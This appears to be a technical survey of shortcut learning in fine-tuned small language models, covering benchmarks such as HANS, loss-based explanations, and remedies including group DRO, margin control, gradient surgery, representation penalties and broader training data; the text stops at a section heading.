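# How to train small language models to reason rather than take shortcuts: contrastive data, reward signals and the alternatives

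## What shortcuts are and how they are told from reasoning

Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to learn a rule that gives right answers on its training data but fails elsewhere. Researchers have described it in image recognition, game playing and text classification. In language models, the problem arises mostly during fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on one task. A fine-tuned model can score very well on questions that resemble its training set without having learned the procedure it appears to use.

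An early, clear example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, then a leading language model, on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was predicting entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis always reuses words from the premise but is entailed only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Random guessing would score 50%. BERT got 95 to 99% of the entailed pairs right but only 4 to 16% of the others, depending on the kind of overlap, and it got none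 of the pairs that swap subject and object right.

The training data explain much of this. MNLI contains 2,158 pairs in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. A model can also handle 133 of the 261 exceptions by learning a second crude rule about negation, because their premises contain a negation that is missing from the hypotheses. The questions were not simply too hard, since crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on the two halves (75% and 77%).

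The overlap shortcut also appears in models newer than BERT. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two models of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a version of MNLI in which overlap predicted the answer in 99% of the examples. Llama 3.2 1B then scored 95.75% where overlap predicted the correct answer and 81.05% on a balanced set where overlap did not predict the answer. This failure is milder than BERT's, but Singh's test is also easier, because the overlap rule is wrong on every pair in the second half of HANS.

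### Shortcut, spurious correlation, genuine reasoning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify the rules a network could learn by how widely they work. Some rules solve the training examples, some of those also solve new examples from the same source, and some of those still work when the examples change systematically. A shortcut meets the first two conditions but not the third. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, so the network learns to classify by position and ignores shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network has no way to determine from them which rule was intended.

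For a reasoning task, then, a shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on the training distribution without the steps the task calls for, and fails when the distribution changes. Shortcuts are made possible by spurious correlations, which are statistical links in the data between a feature and the answer that do not come from whatever determines the answer. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". This correlation is a property of the photographs, and it leads to a shortcut only if a model relies on it.

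An out-of-distribution test exposes reliance on shortcuts by using questions that differ systematically from the training questions. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard enough that most current models struggle with it.

"Genuine reasoning" here means answering by a procedure based on what determines the answer, as shown by tests in which shortcuts fail. The term claims nothing about consciousness or understanding. A model that passes every available test may still rely on a shortcut nobody has thought to test. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule of caution from animal psychology, where a rat that seemed to see colours was in fact smelling the paint. Under this rule, researchers should not attribute a result to a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains it adequately.

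By convention, a small model is a language model with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. BERT falls below this range.

### How 95% turns into a coin toss

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the toy task of deciding whether a + b is at least 10. The shortcut is to ignore b and answer yes whenever a is 5 or more, and no otherwise. This gives the right answer for 7 + 6, but the wrong answer for 6 + 2 (yes) and 3 + 9 (no).

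Suppose a training set has 1,000 such questions, and the two rules agree on 950 of them. A model that has learned only the shortcut scores 95% on this set and about 95% on any new test drawn the same way. The same model scores 50% on a test where the rules agree on half the questions, for large and small a alike, so that a by itself doesn't help predict the answer. It scores zero on the conflicting questions alone, which is why BERT could fall so far below chance on the second half of HANS.

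Real models seldom rely on one cue so completely. Singh also trained the one-billion-parameter models to sort film-review sentences into positive and negative, with the negative ones in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. When 95% of the training examples carried this cue, Llama's accuracy was 17.8 points lower on ordinary text than on text with the cue. At 99%, its accuracy on ordinary text fell to chance (49.0%, against 93.2% for a model trained without the cue). The 49.0% result is fragile, because Singh used a single random seed throughout, and the same model scored 69.6% at 99% in a separate run with 10,000 training examples, the baseline for an attempted repair. The kind of cue matters too. When the cue was a speaker label instead of capitals, Gemma 3 1B still scored 84.2% at 99% on text without the cue.

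### What fine-tuning adjusts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a question x and a given answer y, the training run lowers the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the sum, over every position t, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token given everything before it. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.01. The formula is the same whether the answer is a single word such as "yes" or a full worked solution.

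Full fine-tuning lowers this loss by updating all of a model's weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the model computes with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than d or k. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers in place of nearly 16.8 million, or 0.4%. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

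LoRA's targets are the matrices it corrects. A transformer layer, the building block of these models, has attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the rest to later work. The rank and targets determine which changes to the model are possible, while the loss stays the same as in full fine-tuning.

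### Four kinds of behavioural test

Behavioural tests edit a question and check how this affects the model's answer. Some edits should change the answer and others should not, and the two kinds reveal different faults.

Rewording a problem without changing its meaning is another edit that should not affect a model's answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested this on 677 grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset, either swapping the characters' names or changing number formats ("$5" became "5 dollars"). Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8 to 45.1% of the problems. Changing number formats hurt all three models more than swapping names. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports a smaller effect. On 100 GSM8K problems, the small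 model phi4-mini scored 72.3% on the originals and 68.5% on paraphrases, using a measure that gives heavier rewording more weight.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues count only answers that turn from right to wrong, whereas in Golsefid's averages, answers that turn from wrong to right offset those losses. A model can keep its average while many of its answers change, and such a model is unreliable even if no particular shortcut causes the changes.

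The effect of typing errors, which lowered phi4-mini's score to 47.2%, is harder to interpret. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar losses in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, while filler text did little harm. It also found a drop of 14.7 points in GPT-5.4, a far larger model, with its thinking mode on. Garbled words may cause a model to fail before it starts reasoning, so a failure here is weak evidence of a shortcut. Passing a wording test is also weak evidence of reasoning, because a shortcut can give the same answer when the wording changes. For example, if "doctor" is replaced with "lawyer" in both sentences of a HANS pair, the overlap rule still gives the same wrong answer.

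Changing the numbers in a known problem tests for memorization, since a model that relies on a stored answer should get the new version wrong. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, generates such variants from templates, and the drops in accuracy it reported became a standard argument that language models recite memorized answers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines that argument with three questions: whether the drop is statistically significant for each model, which failure modes could explain it, and whether models are sensitive to larger numbers in the range the benchmark uses. A fair test keeps the new numbers about as large as the old ones, because a model following the right procedure can still make arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers.

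Adding numbers to a problem can also mislead models. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), extra sentences without numbers left accuracy nearly unchanged at first, while extra sentences with numbers cut it by up to 51.55%, plausibly because models tend to use whatever numbers the text supplies. The models also got 20 to 40% of problems right when the study deleted the question. The paper suggests memorization as the cause, but the models may have inferred some of the missing questions, because the story in a word problem often gives away what the question will be.

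The best way to test for a known shortcut is to edit the question so that the answer changes. In HANS, for example, a rule based only on which words occur treats "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor" as the same, so it must get one of the two wrong, and the tester can predict which. Golsefid's suite includes a related test, in which an edit makes the question unanswerable and the correct response is to flag the problem. All four models did so in 92 to 95% of cases when essential information was missing. When the premise was impossible, the three commercial models flagged it in only 7 to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a numerical answer. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, flagged it in 47%. Another language model scored the responses, and its scores were not checked against human graders. These tests catch only the cue that the tester had in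 mind, and a model trained on similar edits may pass by recognising the template.

Tests with altered rules go furthest from the training data, because the problem looks familiar but the rule that determines the answer has changed. For example, 5 + 5 is written as 10 in ordinary arithmetic but as 11 in base 9, and a model that recites a memorized answer will write 10. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) applies this idea by making small changes to well-known puzzles, and it grades the solution steps as well as the final answer to find where the reasoning fails. Success on such questions is strong evidence that the model has a working procedure, because few texts contain the answer ready-made. Failure is ambiguous, because a model may know how to add and still make mistakes in base 9, as people do.

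### Five remedies, and why small models need one

Developers who find a shortcut in a fine-tuned model can choose from five main proposals. The first is to add more training data of the same kind. The second is to switch from LoRA to full fine-tuning, in case LoRA's small correction to the weights has room only for surface patterns. The third is to keep LoRA but apply it to other parts of the model. The fourth is to use contrastive data, made either of contrast pairs (two nearly identical questions whose small difference changes the correct answer) or of preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same question). The fifth is to train with reward signals, which score the model's own attempts by the final answer alone (outcome reward) or by the intermediate steps (process reward). The choice is supposed to follow one principle, that the training objective must give the model no advantage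 for taking shortcuts.

The choice comes up constantly with small models because almost anyone can train one. Singh's runs needed between 2,000 and 10,000 examples and three passes over them. A narrow dataset of that size easily contains a cue that nobody noticed. Small models also have fewer training options, because they often fail every attempt at a hard question, and an outcome reward that is zero for all attempts gives training no direction. If a model solves a given question 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or 85%. Its developers are then likely to fall back on training it to copy given answers, which is also how BERT learned its overlap rule.

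## Why a training objective must penalise shortcuts

Fine-tuning changes a model in whatever direction lowers its loss, so the principle behind the five remedies concerns what a shortcut costs. Take one training set and two models, one that follows the shortcut and one that follows the intended rule. The cost of the shortcut is the difference between their average losses:

cost = L(shortcut) − L(intended rule)

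The principle is that developers can count on training to remove a shortcut only if the training objective penalises it. A penalty does not guarantee removal, because a model can keep the shortcut and memorise the examples where it fails.

### What 95% agreement costs

Suppose a cue agrees with the right answer to a yes/no question 95% of the time. A model that uses only the cue does best by giving a probability of 0.95 to the answer that the cue favours. Its average cross-entropy loss is then

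−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199

in nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms. The rare exceptions account for 0.150 of this, and all the other questions together for 0.049. A model that applies the true rule with full confidence has a loss of zero, so the shortcut costs 0.199 nats per question.

Only the proportions enter the formula. More data of the same kind therefore leaves the cost where it was, while more exceptions raise it:

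| Cue right | Cue wrong | Agreement | Best cue-only loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 95% | 0.199 |
| 9,500 | 500 | 95% | 0.199 |
| 950 | 150 | 86% | 0.398 |
| 950 | 950 | 50% | 0.693 |

At 50% agreement the cue is worthless, and the loss is 0.693 (ln 2), the same as for a coin toss. Reaching that point requires adding 900 more exceptions to the original thousand questions, but the first 100 already double the loss.

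If the cue agrees with every training answer, relying on it doesn't increase the training loss. As with the stars and moons, the shortcut and the true rule then fit the data equally well, and the model usually learns the easier one. Under the principle, full fine-tuning and different LoRA targets can make a difference only in this case, by changing which rule training reaches more easily or whether it can reach the true rule at all.

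### Two theorems about screening and coverage

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to formalise the tie as a theorem about models trained with outcome rewards. They split a question into a causal feature C (the logical structure that leads to the right answer), a shortcut feature S (a pattern that correlates with the right answer only in the training data) and noise. The reward R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

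Their first theorem needs two assumptions. One is screening, written R ⊥ C | S: on the training data, C adds nothing to a prediction of the reward that already uses S. The other is that S is much easier to learn than C, where ease depends on the smallest number of examples that a randomly initialised model needs to learn the feature. From these, Chen and colleagues conclude that training "admits" an internal representation Z* that depends on the shortcut alone, earns the reward, and satisfies

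I(Z*; C | S) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that Z* contains no information about the causal feature beyond what the shortcut provides. If screening holds only approximately, this mutual information is small instead of zero.

In the yes/no example, C identifies the exceptions that S gets wrong, and the information it adds is exactly the 0.199 nats of extra loss from using the shortcut. Exact screening therefore demands that the shortcut add no extra loss, which means the cue must always agree with the answer. Even then, "admits" means only that a shortcut solution exists. To show that training favours it, the proof assumes that shortcuts are easier and does not analyse gradient descent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the result may weaken where the spurious correlation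 is hard to learn or the true mechanism is simple. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model. If that model can already add, it may need very few examples to learn whether a + b is at least 10, so the true rule could be easier than the shortcut.

The second theorem concerns data. Chen and colleagues group all possible questions by the reasoning they require and define the coverage η as the share of this space in which the shortcut agrees with that reasoning. On an out-of-distribution test, they derive

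loss ≥ (1 − η) · δ

where δ is a lower limit on the average loss wherever the shortcut and the reasoning disagree. If η is 0.6 and δ is 0.693, the loss is at least 0.277. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Chen and colleagues take this as the reason why more data of the same kind may fail to repair reasoning.

But the proof assumes that the model's prediction equals f(S(X)), a function of the shortcut alone. Such a model must fail wherever the shortcut fails, no matter how long it trained. The theorem doesn't show that training has to produce such a model, which is the point in dispute when the training set contains counterexamples. Counterexamples could help mainly by leading a model to abandon the shortcut, and the bound doesn't apply to a model that has done so.

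### How a shortcut survives its own cost

The simple version of the principle fails in an experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Each item in the data has a label, +1 or −1, and 300 numbers from which to predict it. One number is the label itself, so a model can predict every label correctly from it alone. Another is a cue that matches the label in 90% of items, multiplied by ten to make it prominent. The other 298 are random noise.

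Relying on the cue alone gives a loss of 0.325 nats per item, and relying on the true feature gives a loss of zero. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the 300 numbers, on 1,000 items. It reached 100% accuracy in training, but scored below 40% on a test where the cue matched the label in only 10% of items, even after 50,000 passes over the training data.

The model had combined the cue with memorisation. On new items it was right about 90% of the time when the cue was right, and about 30% of the time when the cue was wrong. In training it had also got the exceptions right, by using their noise. An item's 298 random numbers identify it, so a model can label an exception correctly without learning anything that carries over to new items. The training loss fell to around 10⁻⁹, so the combination had avoided almost all of the 0.325 nats of loss.

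This explains how the shortcut could survive, but not why the model preferred it to the true feature, which was simpler and also had a loss near zero. Puli and colleagues trace the preference to margins. An item's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow. Once a linear model gets every training item right, further training moves it towards the max-margin solution, which keeps every margin above a fixed minimum with the smallest weights. The cue is ten times as large as the true feature, so it needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. Memorising an exception also takes little weight. Weights that copy one exception's noise shift that item's output by about 298 units and any other item's by only about 17 (√298), up or down.

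Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the true feature when few training items contradict the cue, the noise has enough dimensions and the cue is prominent enough. This can happen even in a model with fewer weights than training items, so an oversized model is not the only explanation. The proof covers linear models and artificial data. Neural networks trained on similar data showed the same failure, but Puli and colleagues did not test models that write out a solution step by step.

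The principle should therefore require that a shortcut still be penalised when the model can also memorise the exceptions. A model with a billion weights has little to memorise if there are 50 exceptions, and more if there are 950 varied ones. Larger samples of the same data might also help, because they raise the number of exceptions from 50 to 500, although the penalty stays at 0.199 nats.

Near-ties are also more common than the simple calculation suggests, so the details of training matter more. In one of Puli and colleagues' image tasks, a network had to recognise blond hair in photographs, with gender as the misleading cue. Changing only the learning rate and the weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) shifted accuracy on the worst-affected group by more than 20 points.

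Their own remedy, margin control, removes the reward for ever-greater confidence. The simplest of the four losses they tried is

L = cross-entropy + λ · |f(x)|²

where f(x) is the model's raw output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that relies on a cue tends to have large margins on ordinary items and small ones on the exceptions, whereas the true feature can give every item the same margin. Penalising large margins therefore favours the true feature. In a text task, classifying online comments as toxic when mentions of demographic groups were the misleading cue, the four losses raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.1% to between 67.8 and 69.9%. They still reached 65.6 to 67.8%, against 60.7% for ordinary training, when nobody labelled the groups even for tuning. These are averages of only two runs, and on a classification task.

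### Reweighting the exceptions

Unlike margin control, most methods that alter the loss need some knowledge of the cue, because they have to find the items where the shortcut and the true rule disagree before they can give those items more weight. The shortcut and the true rule differ in loss only on those items.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, takes them from labels that people supply. In its best-known form, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developers divide the training set into groups by cue and answer. Training then minimises the largest of the group losses instead of the average:

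minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. For simplicity, the 1,000 questions form two groups, the 950 where the cue is right and the 50 where it is wrong. The best cue-only model under ordinary training has a loss of 0.05 on the large group and 3.00 on the small one. A cue-only model minimises the larger of the two losses by giving the cue's answer a probability of 0.5, which makes the loss 0.693 on both groups. Group DRO thus raises the loss from using the shortcut as much as 900 new exceptions would, in effect by counting each existing exception 19 times, but the model still has only 50 exceptions to memorise.

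That limit appeared when Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the sentence-pair collection from which it had learned the overlap rule. The cue this time was a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which often accompanies contradictions. They divided the 206,175 training pairs into six groups, the smallest with 1,521 pairs. When they trained until both models fitted at least 99% of the pairs in every group, there was almost no loss left to redistribute, and accuracy on the worst group was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with group DRO. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group, against 66.0% for ordinary training, and its average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower (81.4% against 82.8%).

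Puli and colleagues also find in their analysis that a linear model trained to convergence on reweighted data reaches the same max-margin solution as one trained on the original data. Discarding ordinary items until the groups are balanced leads to a different solution that may depend less on the cue, but the smaller dataset is easier to overfit.

Group DRO also needs someone to identify and label the cue beforehand. Just Train Twice, a later method, avoids the labels by training a first model normally and then giving more weight to the examples it gets wrong. This fails when the cue is strong, because the first model makes too few mistakes. When Singh tried it on Llama 3.2 1B with film reviews whose capitalisation indicated the answer in 99% of cases, the first model got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong.

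Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoided labels in another way when they applied group reweighting to reasoning models in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on outcome rewards, grouped the maths questions by how often the model had recently solved them within eight attempts, and gave more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The share of test questions that the models solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 9 to 13% relative to the same training without reweighting. However, this method gives less weight to questions the model often solves, including those it solves by a shortcut. The models became more accurate at mathematics, but they may not have relied less on shortcuts.

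### Editing the gradient

SART, or shortcut-aware reasoning training, is the method that Cao and colleagues tested on the toy task about a + b. It looks for shortcuts in the gradients, which are the changes to the weights that each training item calls for. The method needs a small validation set that follows the true rule, and it computes two quantities for each training item:

- A is the cosine similarity between the item's gradient and the validation set's gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.
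- R is the share of the item's gradient that comes from the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning steps before it.

An item is suspect if A is below 0.3 or R is above 0.5. Its ShortcutScore S is the amount by which A falls below 0.3 plus the amount by which R exceeds 0.5, and its weight in training is e^(−3S). For example, an item with A = 0 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and keeps about a sixth of its normal weight. SART then performs "gradient surgery" on the suspect items. It removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient if A is too low, and halves the part that comes from the answer if R is too high.

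Across three synthetic tasks, accuracy on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 19.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 87.9% with SART. Reweighting alone reached 40.1%, surgery alone 40.5% and group DRO 36.0%. The chosen settings came from a search over 80 combinations, but the search results list only 74.2% for them.

One step of the surgery is hard to justify. Removing the part of a gradient that opposes the validation gradient makes sense, but for every item with A below 0.3, SART removes the part along the validation gradient, whether it opposes that gradient or agrees with it. For an item with A = 0.2, the removed part would have reduced the validation loss. It is unclear why the full method then does so much better than reweighting alone.

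The test is also easier than it looks. The model had 3.2 million parameters, far fewer than even a small language model. Cao and colleagues report that 70% of the training items followed the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule, so most training labels were apparently wrong where the two rules conflict. If so, the shortcut had a lower training loss than the true rule, and a model that learned it was fitting its data. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.2% on conflicting sums, about what one would expect in that case. The reliable evidence for the true rule was in the 500 validation items, which SART used to steer training.

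### Penalising entangled representations

Singh's remedy adds a penalty on the model's internal representations. It relies on probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict some property of a text from the numbers inside the model. One probe predicts the right answer and another predicts the cue, and each yields a direction, w_c for the answer and w_s for the cue. Singh calls the overlap between them correlation-dependent representational entanglement, or CDRE:

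CDRE = |cos(w_c, w_s)|

An overlap of 0 means the model represents the answer and the cue independently, and an overlap of 1 means they share a direction. Training minimises the usual loss plus 0.1 times a penalty on this overlap in the last layer. After the first 50 steps, training refits the probes every ten steps on a separate set of examples balanced for the cue.

The table gives accuracy on test sets where the cue does not help, after training on data in which the cue was present or predictive in 99% of examples:

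| Cue | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CDRE penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Speaker label | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

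Singh's explanation is that the penalty brought no gain on speaker labels because it had nothing to correct. Both models could detect the label almost perfectly, but its direction was already nearly independent of the answer's (CDRE below 0.01). On capitals, the penalty reduced Llama's CDRE from 0.28 to 0.07. If this pattern holds up, developers could use CDRE to decide whether a known cue needs treatment.

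All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two quite different tasks, and both losses are exactly 0.2. Independent training runs would rarely produce such regular differences, so there is reason to be cautious about these results. The appendix plots curves for further random seeds, but none for training with the penalty. Until someone repeats the experiment, the size of the effect is uncertain.

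The penalty also depends on examples in which the developers have labelled the cue and separated it from the answer, much as SART depends on its 500 validation items. Developers could instead add these examples to the training data, which would directly increase the training loss from using the shortcut. Neither Singh nor Cao and colleagues compare their method with doing this.

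## The case for more data

Adding examples is the simplest remedy for a shortcut, because the model, the loss and the training method stay the same. The best argument for it is that a larger sample contains more of the rare cases where shortcuts fail. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer to one question in 1,000. A training set of 1,000 questions then has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such question, in which case the shortcut answers every training question correctly. With 10,000 questions, that chance falls below 0.005%.

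People use "more data" to mean three different changes. In a toy task, a model must decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to look only at a. *More of the same* means adding sums from the same source, where the shortcut still works for 95% of them. *Wider coverage* means adding sums that the source rarely produces, such as 6 + 2 and 3 + 9, so the shortcut fails more often. *Better solutions* means replacing a bare "no" with something like "6 + 2 = 8, which is less than 10, so no", usually written by a stronger model (the teacher).

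With a better solution, the shortcut predicts the final "no" as often as before, but it cannot predict the sum, 8. If b is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, a model that looks only at a has a loss of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats on the sum in every question, whereas with bare answers the shortcut's average loss was 0.199 nats. The model has to use b to avoid this loss, although it could still write the correct sum and then base its answer on a alone.

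### Varied prompts and worked solutions

Many researchers think that models trained with SFT memorise their training data, while models trained with rewards generalise. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that narrow training data explain much of the difference. One of its two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training set had 3,981 positions, each with the correct next move. The grid was always 6×6 with one box, and the moves were always called up, down, left and right.

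After SFT on the moves alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of new Sokoban puzzles of the same kind, but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Lin, Sang and colleagues then ran a test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but kept using the old names even when the prompt gave new ones.

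Ignoring the prompt had cost nothing in training, because the names never changed. Lin, Sang and colleagues therefore replaced them in each example with four random words and explained the words in the prompt. A model that ignores the explanation can only guess which of the four words to use, which costs ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per move. They also tried worked solutions, alone and together with varied names. The table shows the share of puzzles that Qwen solved:

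| Training data | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | 10×10 grid, two boxes | New names in prompt, old names scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% | 0% |
| Worked solutions | 100% | 22–80% | 28% | 3% |
| Worked solutions, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40% | 0% |

Varying the names removed the shortcut it targeted, but only worked solutions improved performance on harder puzzles. Results were similar on the other task, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In ordinary SFT, jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10. When they counted as 5 or 7 in the test, Qwen's success rate was 23 to 25% after ordinary SFT and 70 to 71% after SFT with varied card values. On hands with numbers larger than any in training, varied values left the success rate at 3%, while worked solutions raised it to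 80%. Llama 3.1 8B showed much the same pattern on both tasks.

These results support wider coverage and better solutions, but they provide little evidence about volume, since varying the names changed only the wording of the examples. However, the worked solutions came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin, Sang and colleagues had first trained with rewards on the same tasks, so the successful SFT runs relied indirectly on reward training. They also reported, for every method, the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

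Solution quality also matters when the questions stay the same. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-8B on the same set of about 20,000 maths questions with different sets of solutions. The untrained model scored 76.8% on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems. Long solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher raised this to 90.1%, while short human-written solutions, some with missing steps, lowered it to 72.5%. On programming problems, which the training set did not cover, the teacher's solutions raised the score from 29.1% to 31.0%, while the human ones lowered it to 7.9%.

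### Why volume alone falls short

An older experiment shows that a large sample can guarantee little. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated sets of 560,000 simple logic problems and trained BERT on them. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil") and asks whether a statement follows. One program picked facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. Another chose the answers first and then picked facts and rules consistent with them. Either program could produce any problem the format allows.

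Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on problems from the random-draw program. It scored 95.5% on new six-step problems from that program, but only 57.3% on six-step problems from the answer-first program. When they trained it on a mixture of both, it scored 95.6% on mixed six-step problems, but only 55.2% after they slightly altered the answer-first program. BERT is large enough to solve every problem of this kind, as they showed by setting its weights by hand.

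The trained model relied partly on the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never undoes an existing proof, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the random-draw set, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules. Because this pattern follows from logic, any program that generates problems will probably produce it unless it deliberately counteracts it.

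To remove the cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. BERT's score on six-step problems from the answer-first program rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But keeping the training set at its original size meant generating ten times as many problems, and other cues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. If the rarer answer makes up a share q of the problems with a given cue, then balancing them without losing any volume requires

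k = 1 / (2q)

times as many problems. Among problems with 15 facts, the rarer answer had a share of about 9%, so k is about 5.5. Fixing the average rule length as well reduced the share to 2.5% (k = 20), and fixing the number of rules too reduced it to 0.9% (k = 55.6).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues is computationally infeasible, which is true if problems are generated at random and most are discarded. But a developer who knows the cue can construct the missing cases directly, with much less computation. Removing every cue may also be unnecessary, as long as the remaining ones predict the answer much less well than the intended procedure does. Neither point helps with cues that nobody has noticed.

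### A shortcut that fails often and still survives

Wider coverage can also fail. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions. Given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, for example, the model had to give c without writing any steps. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, it solved every problem of up to five steps and 99% of six-step problems. When the training set had the equations in varied orders, it solved 37 to 43% of the five-step problems.

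With a fixed order, each equation uses the result just before it, so the model never has to look for a variable. The model trained on varied orders apparently learned to string the numbers together with their signs, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This gives the right answer unless an equation subtracts a variable. If b = 3 − a, for example, the 6 and the 2 change sign and the right answer is −1. On five-step problems written in the order of calculation, the model solved 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 3 to 5% when more than one did.

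In the training data, each equation after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so only 0.75⁴ = 32% of the five-step problems had no such subtraction. The shortcut could fail on the other 68%, but the model learned it anyway, probably because tracking the variables through five steps without writing anything down was too hard for it.

Adding new problems helped more than reordering existing ones. Lin, Xie and colleagues trained a somewhat larger GPT-2 on every possible ordering of the existing problems, which increased the training set from 850,000 examples to more than 7 million. On the hardest five-step problems, where all four later equations subtract a variable, accuracy was 5 to 23% before and 6 to 16% after. A pretrained version of the model solved 2 to 8% of these problems when trained with 25,000 five-step templates, and 44 to 47% with 500,000. Lin, Xie and colleagues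 call this benefit slight, which understates it, but the model still failed on more than half of the problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model in the experiment above a billion parameters with published scores on these problems after training, solved 40 to 69% of them.

### Long solutions and small students

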